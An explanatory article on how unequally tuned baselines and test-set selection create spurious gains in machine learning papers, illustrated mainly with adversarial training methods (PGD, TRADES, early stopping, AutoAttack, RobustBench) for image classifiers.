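# Reported robustness gains erased by properly tuned simple baselines

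## What a tuned baseline is and how unequal tuning creates a gain

In 2017, Madry and colleagues published a method for training image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered images. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that a classifier trained with a successor, TRADES, misclassified only 43.4% of altered test images, which researchers generally considered a substantial advance. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a classifier with the 2017 method, stopped at the right epoch instead of running to the end, and measured an error rate of 43.2%.

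Machine learning papers usually argue for a new method by comparing it with an old one. The old method, usually the simpler of the two, is the baseline, and the claimed gain is the margin by which the new method beats it. A tuned baseline is one whose settings were searched with about as much effort as the new method's. If the original paper lacks a tuned baseline, a later study (a reassessment) has to run both methods under common conditions to find out how much of the claimed gain remains. None remained in the example above, but part of the gain has remained in other cases, so the claim that a gain came only from tuning needs evidence as much as the original claim did.

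### How researchers train and score a network

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs through labelled examples, compares the network's answers with the correct ones, and changes the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate (how large each change is), the weight decay (how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero) and the number of epochs. During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the researcher may keep any of them, not only the last.

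No single choice of hyperparameters suits every task. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings of AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, on eight tasks. Whichever setting they used for all eight, at least one task came out 19.5% worse, in relative terms, than with the best setting for that task. Algorithms that do away with the learning rate have not removed the problem. Kasimbeg, Roulet and Agarwal (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, found that the best of them still performed slightly worse than a conventional algorithm with similarly calibrated settings.

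Researchers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, and the test set to measure the final model once. They need a separate test set because a model's score is inflated on data that were used to choose it.

Results vary by chance with the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. When Dahl and colleagues retrained a standard image classifier with 20 different seeds, its error ranged from 22.4% to 23.0%.

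Plain test error assumes that the data in use resemble the training data. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption with an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly to make the classifier err. Robust error is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets wrong when the attacker may change each one by up to a fixed limit, called the perturbation radius, or epsilon. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as photographs from a new camera. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as an animal of an unknown species. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) says that models usually do much worse once deployment conditions change, which is why many researchers look for methods that still work under those conditions, or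 that at least detect when conditions have changed.

Such a detector gives every input a score and flags those above a threshold, which is chosen separately. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, say an unfamiliar image, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two unfamiliar images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each unfamiliar image with each familiar one gives four pairs, and the unfamiliar image scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

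### A gain from search alone

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores across configurations follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 1 point. A researcher runs the baseline once, with the settings that came with the code, then tries 20 configurations of the new method and keeps the best.

The baseline's expected score is 50. For the new method, let F(v) be the probability that a single trial scores at most v. The best of n independent trials scores at most v only if all of them do, so

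P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ.

A single trial stays below 51.8 with probability 0.964, but all 20 stay below it with probability 0.964²⁰, or about 0.48. So the best of 20 exceeds 51.8 slightly more often than not, and its expected value is about 51.9. The paper reports a gain of 1.9 points even though neither method is better. Because all 21 trials come from the same distribution, the baseline's single trial is the highest only once in 21 times, and the new method scores higher in about 95% of such papers.

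A few extra trials for the baseline remove most of the illusion:

| Trials for the baseline | Its expected best score | Expected gain of a rival with 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 51.9 | 0 |

Whether the 1.9 points last depends on why the scores differed. If the whole spread comes from real differences between configurations, the winning configuration keeps its lead over an average one on fresh data and with fresh seeds. But that lead comes from the choice of configuration, and 20 trials would have found an equally good one for the baseline. If all the configurations are equally good and only seed noise separates their scores, anyone who retrains the winner with a new seed and scores it on fresh data should expect 50, with no gain. A particular network that came out well by luck may stay good, but the luck does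 not carry over to the next training run. Real cases lie between these extremes. If half the variance comes from real differences between configurations, half the lead survives a rerun.

Repeating an experiment with several seeds, the usual precaution, guards against noise but not against a badly chosen learning rate. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested the claim that Muon, a training algorithm for language models, works better if the weight decay weakens in step with the learning rate than if it stays constant. At one shared setting, the new schedule won by 0.0350 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That was about 35 times the noise between seeds, large enough to pass a significance test. When Xin tuned learning rate and weight decay jointly for each schedule, the gap fell to 0.0026, or 7.4% of its original size. Both schedules did best with much less decay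 than the shared setting used, and the constant schedule, which needed the larger reduction, had been hurt more by that setting. The result comes from a single-author preprint and very small models (1.9 million active parameters). At 15 million, the share of the gap that survived tuning rose to about 21%, though with only one seed per setting. The remaining gap favoured the new schedule on all four seeds at the smallest size.

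### Reporting the budget along with the score

A paper can show how its best score depends on the number of trials. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best validation score for every tuning budget, from one trial up to the number actually run. This requires no further training, because the scores from a random search already give an estimate of F, and the formula above turns that estimate into a curve.

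Their first example was sentiment classification, with 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression did better with up to about ten trials, and the network did better with more. The best validation accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A researcher who had enough compute for five trials and another who had enough for fifty would have published opposite conclusions in good faith.

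A second case closely resembles the worked example. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, compared a new graph-based model with three baselines. Dodge and colleagues estimated that, on average, the word-overlap baseline needed 2 random trials to reach its published score and the new model needed 20. With larger budgets, every model improved substantially on its published score, and the order of the top models changed. The original paper did not report its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges themselves, and other ranges would have given different counts. Such omissions were common. Of fifty papers they drew at random from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, 10% reported the number of trials, and 8% reported the ranges searched.

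Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is too low on average, because it in effect redraws from the observed scores with replacement and sometimes draws the same one twice. In their simulations, nominal 95% confidence intervals from resampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials. They supplied an unbiased version of the estimator, and Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, added confidence bands that are valid for the whole curve at once. With 48 trials for each of two language models, DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, the bands gave strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better at every budget, so the technique can support claims of improvement as well as undermine them.

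Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal tuning, however. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW over two ranges of hyperparameters, one inside the other, that both looked sensible beforehand. In simulated searches of 20 trials on one image classifier, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one, so the choice of range alone made a difference of 1.6 points. They conclude that the tuning procedure, including the ranges, is part of the method. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, since nobody can count the years of experience that went into the customary ranges for a popular model.

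A partial check of baseline tuning is still better than none. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training problems for language models that reason, sweeps six learning rates for two of its baselines. Neither baseline exceeded about 35% accuracy at any learning rate, well below the new method. This rules out the most obvious explanation for the gap, a poorly chosen learning rate, but the sweep covers only one hyperparameter and one seed, so other explanations remain possible.

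### Other sources of a spurious gain

**Copied baselines.** Rerunning an old method costs money, so authors often take its score or settings from an earlier paper. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several papers on faster language model training had borrowed their AdamW baseline from the published settings of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as those many new algorithms claimed. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Giving both algorithms in a comparison the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one of the rivals, and about 0.1 for AdamW.

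A baseline score copied from an earlier paper can mislead even if the baseline was tuned well, because it may have been tuned for a different goal. Dahl and colleagues trained the same classifier with the same algorithm on two schedules, one of 233,333 steps and one of 186,666, and reached practically the same error. Someone who copied the longer run from a paper concerned only with accuracy, and compared it with a new method on the shorter schedule, could report a 20% saving in training time that had nothing to do with the method.

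A new paper may also use a larger network or richer data augmentation (altered copies of the training images, such as crops and mirror images) and credit the whole improvement to its central idea. The effect of these changes can easily be as large as the gains in dispute. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, the same 2017 defence, with the best checkpoint chosen in the same way, had a robust error of 46.7% on a small network and 43.2% on a wide one. If a comparison had changed both the network and the method, readers could not tell which one caused the 3.5-point improvement.

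**Test-set selection.** If researchers choose settings or checkpoints by their test scores, the test set becomes a validation set, and no independent data remains for measuring performance. In the worked example, the published number would be 51.9 even if every point above 50 were noise. Some datasets make this hard to avoid. The test labels of ImageNet, a well-known image-classification dataset, are not public, so researchers report scores on its validation images, which makes the evaluation less trustworthy, as Mucsányi and colleagues remark. A comparison is most distorted when only one side selects by test score. The 43.4% and 43.2% at the outset both came from the checkpoints with the best test score, so that comparison was at least even in this respect.

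On a small test set, changing the random seed can be enough to produce a respectable gain. AIME'24, a mathematics competition used to test language models, has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine trained models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to sample answers. The standard deviation across seeds was between 5 and 15 points. The improvements that several recent methods had claimed over one small base model were all within the range of that model's own variation. Training seeds can matter as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied more across three training runs that differed only in the seed than they did with any change of data or recipe that the researchers tried.

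With noise this large, researchers can also improve a reported result by trying many seeds and choosing the best. Dodge and colleagues mention a follow-up to the language model BERT in which researchers matched the original's test results by reporting the best of 20 or of 100 random initialisations. They disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

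## Early stopping and the gains of newer adversarial training methods

The 2017 defence in the opening example is adversarial training. Researchers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal in one formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

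Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. S contains every change δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

Most of the experiments below use the ℓ∞ limit, which lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most a radius ε. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 levels in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A few experiments instead use ℓ2, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

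### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which has three parts:

1. **Random start.** The attacker adds a random change to the image, within the limit.
2. **Signed gradient step.** The attacker computes the gradient, which tells how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value, and moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so all values move by the same amount.
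3. **Projection.** Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, the attacker cuts it back to ε.

The attacker then repeats the second and third parts a set number of times. In symbols, each repetition replaces δ with

clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ).

Suppose ε = 8, α = 2, the random start raised one colour value by 5, and the gradient for that value stays positive. The first step brings the change to 7 and the second to 9, which the projection reduces to 8.

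During training, the program attacks each batch of images in this way and then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem implies that this update reduces the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the method works in practice. It takes a lot of computation because every attack step requires another pass through the network.

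PGD can miss the worst change, so the robust error it measures is a lower bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is evidence that the measured error is close to the true one. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Their main test on colour photographs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a wide network against 7-step PGD at radius 8/255. It misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images and 54.2% of images altered by a 20-step attack. Their published learning curves show the loss on the training images falling steadily, but this does not show whether robustness on new images had begun to decline.

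### TRADES

Two years later, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. One is the natural error, the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The other is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the border between two classes that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

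min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ ∈ S} L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and altered images. The attacker in TRADES tries to move the output away from the network's output for the original image, rather than away from the correct label as in the 2017 method.

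The factor 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the researcher gives up for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

For its main result, "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" set the weight on the robustness term of its method, TRADES, to 6 and trained a wide network on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack, the network's error was 43.4%, against 53.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, a claimed gain of 9.6 points. Its error on unaltered images was higher, at 15.1% against 12.7%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, where attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

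### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment and recorded robust error on the test images throughout. They trained a wide network for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust error on the training images kept falling, so the network was getting better at withstanding attacks only on images it had already seen, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

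Few researchers would have looked for this loss of robustness late in training. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps improving or levels off, and researchers commonly train for as long as possible. Ordinary test error followed that pattern here too, falling from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Someone who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have kept the last checkpoint and lost 8.2 points of robustness.

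The same thing happened on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Limit | Robust error at best checkpoint | Robust error at end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
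| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows have the largest increases but are the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, rather than training their own from the start. Ordinary error also rose, by 13.5 and 23.1 points, and fluctuated widely between epochs, so something besides robust overfitting may have gone wrong. They also give three different radii for the ℓ2 experiment. The SVHN and CIFAR results are sounder because Rice and colleagues trained those networks from the start, and ordinary error rose in only one of the six runs, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 limit.

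Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules in place of the two abrupt learning-rate cuts. With each one, the best checkpoint was worse and the error still rose afterwards. Doubling the network's width lowered the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but this still left a gap of 7 points between the two.

### TRADES with and without early stopping

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before test performance declines. TRADES already used it. Zhang and colleagues describe training for 100 epochs, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but their released code stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the cut had the run's best test score.

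They then retrained TRADES on the longer 2017 schedule. Its best checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1%, slightly better than with its own schedule, and its final checkpoint had 50.6%. They also evaluated the early-stopped PGD network with the same 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, and measured 42.3%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Their own slightly stronger version of the attack raised the figures to 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for the retrained TRADES network, so the familiar comparison of 43.2% with 43.4% is a little unfair to PGD training.

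| Training method | Robust error at best checkpoint | Robust error at end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

PGD training is ahead by 1.8 points if both methods stop early, and TRADES is ahead by 0.8 if both run to the end. Comparing an early-stopped TRADES network with a fully trained PGD network gives TRADES a 6.4-point advantage. The 2019 comparison was probably of this kind, because the 53.0% error that Zhang and colleagues cited for the baseline is much closer to its error at the end of training than at the best checkpoint.

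The small differences within each column deserve little weight, because the standard deviations that Rice and colleagues report cover the last epochs of a single run, not variation between seeds. They also describe the shared architecture as 28 layers deep, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 34. If the baseline did use the shallower network, it was probably at a disadvantage.

One of their comparisons is unfair to TRADES. Under the ℓ2 limit, its best robust error was 53.6%, against 28.4% for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had published no settings for that case, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings that had worked for PGD training. The 25-point gap suggests poor settings, since the two methods otherwise perform almost equally. Rice and colleagues do not use this result in their argument against TRADES.

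### Other remedies for overfitting

Early stopping is one of several standard defences against overfitting, and Rice and colleagues tested the others on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. ℓ1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and ℓ2 regularization, also called weight decay, penalizes their squares. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For each technique, they searched over its main setting, such as the width of the cutout square (2 to 20 pixels), and reported the best setting.

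| Technique | Robust error at best checkpoint | Robust error at end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7% | – |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The main text and the appendix give different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty, but both are higher than the error with early stopping. No technique used without early stopping did better than early stopping alone. Weak settings failed to stop the overfitting, and strong ones constrained the network so much that it fitted even the training images poorly. Adding the ℓ2 penalty or mixup to early stopping improved the result by 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively, which is too little to distinguish from noise in single runs.

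Extra data did help. The researchers took 500,000 unlabelled images from another collection, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and filled half of every training batch with them. Combined with early stopping, this reduced robust error to 40.2%, 6.5 points below early stopping alone.

Robust error with the extra images varied by almost 10 points late in training, and the 40.2% figure is the lowest value. But sampling error on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is only about half a point, so most of the variation reflects real differences between checkpoints, and the selected network was more robust than neighbouring checkpoints. The method also takes about twice as much computation per epoch. Its gain comes from additional data, so it does not contradict the claim that new training algorithms had added little.

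### Checkpoints chosen on the test set

All the "best" figures above come from the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test set, and selecting a checkpoint this way inflates its score. Rice and colleagues acknowledged the problem and ran a check. They removed 1,000 images from the training set, trained the smaller network on the rest, and chose the checkpoint by its robust performance on those 1,000 images. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set.

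The dip after the first learning-rate cut is a property of the training run, not an accident of the particular test images. The validation curve, measured on 1,000 other images, dipped at the same place, and the network selected using those images did only 0.2 points worse on the test set than the best checkpoint. Even a small validation set can locate the dip, because sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. That is too large for ranking two similar checkpoints but small compared with a rise of 8 points.

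The check covers one run of the smaller network and does not include TRADES. It therefore gives much stronger support for the large effect, that early stopping recovers most of the lost robustness, than for any ranking of two early-stopped methods that differ by a point.

### A stronger attack

PGD gives only a lower bound on robust error, so an early-stopped network could look good under PGD and fail against a better attack. In an independent test, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one searches at random without gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. They applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks and, for all but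 one, found a higher robust error than the original paper had reported.

| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | Reported robust error | Robust error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| TRADES | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 42.0% | 46.6% |

The early-stopped network kept nearly all of its advantage over the 2017 network. In April 2020, Rice and colleagues noted that it ranked first among the tested defences that used no additional data.

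The tie with TRADES is less certain. The reported error of 42.0% matches the double-width network of Rice and colleagues, not the one they had compared with TRADES. In their experiments, doubling the width had lowered robust error by 1.4 points. If the benefit is similar under AutoAttack, an early-stopped PGD network of the usual width would have an error of about 48%, roughly one point worse than TRADES. About one point of TRADES's nine-point gain may therefore remain. This estimate is rough, and the radius used for TRADES was also very slightly smaller (0.031 instead of 8/255, or 0.0314).

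AutoAttack also lowered some of the baseline's scores. On CIFAR-100, the early-stopped baseline's robust error was 71.9% under PGD but 81.1% under AutoAttack, so PGD had considerably overstated its robustness.

### The claim about "virtually all" recent gains

Rice and colleagues write in their abstract that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. The published conference version has the same wording. The description accompanying their code makes a stronger claim in a heading, "No algorithmic improvements over PGD-based adversarial training".

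Their experiments are narrower. The paper cites four works as examples of recent gains: TRADES, feature denoising, logit pairing, and ME-Net, which uses matrix estimation. Its latest version, including the appendices, reports retraining only one of these, TRADES. The only other method it reports retraining is a one-step form of adversarial training, which replaces PGD with a single large gradient step to save computation. The one-step form's best robust error on CIFAR-10 was 53.7%, so it would not count as a gain in robustness over PGD training.

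The argument for the other three is indirect. Rice and colleagues describe TRADES as the state of the art on several benchmarks, and a baseline that equals the best published score also does at least as well as the methods with lower scores, provided that the tests were comparable. This supports the word "matched". One of the other ideas might still improve a PGD network that also stops early, but only retraining that network with and without the idea could settle this.

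Croce and Hein attacked the version of ME-Net that combines it with adversarial training, and its robust error rose from the reported 47.2% to 73.7%, well above the 56.0% of the original 2017 network. Most of that version's claimed robustness came from a weak attack in the original evaluation, regardless of when training stopped. For logit pairing, Rice and colleagues cite *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, whose title is more a warning about the method than a claim of progress. They report no experiment of their own on feature denoising.

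## Which later adversarial training methods beat a tuned baseline

TRADES had used early stopping from the beginning, and once the older method, PGD training, did too, TRADES no longer had a clear lead. This was odd, because TRADES still had its new loss. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for an explanation in the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods and found that the methods used very different training settings.

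Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes (the number of images per update) from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Four papers set the weight decay to 0.0001, nine to 0.0002 and eight to 0.0005. The 2017 PGD network and TRADES both used 0.0002. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, so their baseline differed from the two older networks in weight decay as well as stopping point.

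### Weight decay, batch size and schedule

Pang and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by changing one setting at a time in PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The table gives their results for WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
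|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Lowering weight decay from the highest of these values to the lowest reduces robust accuracy by over 7 points under PGD and almost 6 under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changes, so a researcher who tuned weight decay in the usual way would see no reason to prefer one value. Rice and colleagues had varied weight decay too, but their grid started at 0.0005 and went up in factors of ten, so it could not show the loss of robustness at smaller values.

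Networks with low weight decay learned faster and began to overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues checked whether those networks had trained for too long. They cut the learning rate at epoch 40, just before overfitting began, instead of at epoch 100. The network with a decay of 0.0005 remained more robust than those with lower decay.

Batch size had a similar effect. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 56.6% at a batch size of 128 to 50.2% at 512. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought it back to 55.5%. Gradually increasing the learning rate or the perturbation radius at the start of training made less than a percentage point of difference.

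One popular change to the training schedule weakens the attack in the early epochs by letting it stop after fewer steps. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, this raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 4 points. It lowered robust accuracy by less than 1 point under PGD, but by 2 to 2.5 points under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

Some of these experiments are less careful than others. Pang and colleagues report that Adam does 4 to 5 points worse than the usual training algorithm, but they tried Adam at only one learning rate. They also kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, apparently on the test images, which slightly inflates all their scores.

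### Earlier defences under one setting

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES. Their results for the two methods at two values of weight decay, on the same network and under AutoAttack, show how easily a difference in settings can pass for a difference in methods:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

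Within each column, TRADES beats PGD training by about 2 points. Comparing TRADES at 0.0005 with PGD training at 0.0002 would show a gain of 5.1 points, while swapping the settings would make TRADES look 1.3 points worse.

The table also improves on the earlier comparison by Rice and colleagues, in which the two methods were roughly equal. Under AutoAttack, with shared settings, TRADES leads PGD training by 1.6 points, compared with the 9.6 originally claimed. Results from five retrainings of a nearly identical TRADES network had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so seed noise is unlikely to account for the lead, though Pang and colleagues report only one run of PGD training. When they added other tricks to both methods, such as a smoother activation function, the gap between the best versions narrowed to 0.9 points.

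TRADES reached 54.4% robust accuracy when retrained with a weight decay of 0.0005 on a network twice as wide. That was higher than any published result without additional data on the AutoAttack list used for comparison, including results from several methods proposed as improvements on TRADES.

Pang and colleagues retrained only two other methods, both designed for speed. The same change of weight decay improved these by 1.1 and 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for PGD training. A shared setting therefore does not help every method equally, and the roughly 17 other methods might have gained more or less than TRADES did. Pang and colleagues make the same point, and ask researchers to retrain earlier defences with better settings before dismissing them.

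### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The attack used to measure robustness also has settings, and choosing them poorly makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* attributes the failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and usual loss function.

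The replacement for the fixed step size starts at twice the perturbation radius. At preset points, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is a problem because it depends on how confident the network is. If a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2, the correct class gets a probability of about 98%, and the attacker can follow the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust.

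Croce and Hein use a loss in which the scale cancels:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the new loss equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. For one published defence, robust accuracy was 89.5% under the attack with cross-entropy and zero under the attack with the new loss. The original paper had reported 31.4%. Of the 49 networks tested, 13 lost more than 10 points.

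RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To make evaluation with one standard attack meaningful, its maintainers accept only networks that have usable gradients, classify without randomness, and do not run an optimisation loop for each input. Defences that break these rules often just obstruct gradient-based attacks without becoming more robust. The maintainers also accept results from attacks designed against a particular defence, and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

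In late 2020, early-stopped PGD training ranked 17th on the leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 53.4%. TRADES ranked 19th and the 2017 PGD network ranked 29th. Sixteen later defences ranked below the 2017 network, although some of them used smaller networks. Only three entries without additional data ranked above the retuned TRADES.

### Gains from algorithms

One of those three entries used adversarial weight perturbation. Before each update, this method shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the update using the shifted weights, then undoes the shift. This steers training towards weights that remain robust when changed slightly. The entry reached 56.2% on WideResNet-34-10, 2.2 points above the retuned TRADES on the same architecture. Since different groups trained the two networks, some of that difference may again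 come from training settings.

The advantage was smaller when both methods used additional training images. Weight perturbation reached 60.0%, and an older method had already reached 59.5% on the same network. A plausible reason is that weight perturbation mainly reduces overfitting, which additional images also do.

Weight averaging is even simpler. It keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final model. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) multiply the old average by 0.9995 at every update and add 0.0005 times the current weights, which effectively averages over roughly the last five epochs. On ResNet-18, this raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%.

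Most of that 6.2-point gain may come from a weak baseline. Pang and colleagues had trained the same type of network with PGD, without averaging, and measured 48.5% under AutoAttack. Both groups used the same batch size, weight decay and initial learning rate, but Pan and Yao raised and lowered the learning rate gradually, whereas Pang and colleagues cut it sharply near the end. Rice and colleagues had already found that gradual schedules give worse checkpoints. The averaged network scores only about 2 points higher than the 48.5% network, and part of that could be due to label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels), which Pang and colleagues found to add up to 0.7 points on this network.

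### Gains from data and scale

Much larger gains came from more training images. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, a copy of the leaderboard's documentation from about early 2022, lists a series of networks from two related papers, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021):

| Training images | 18-layer network | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
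|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | – | – | 57.1% |
| With additional real images | – | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| With 100 million generated images | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |

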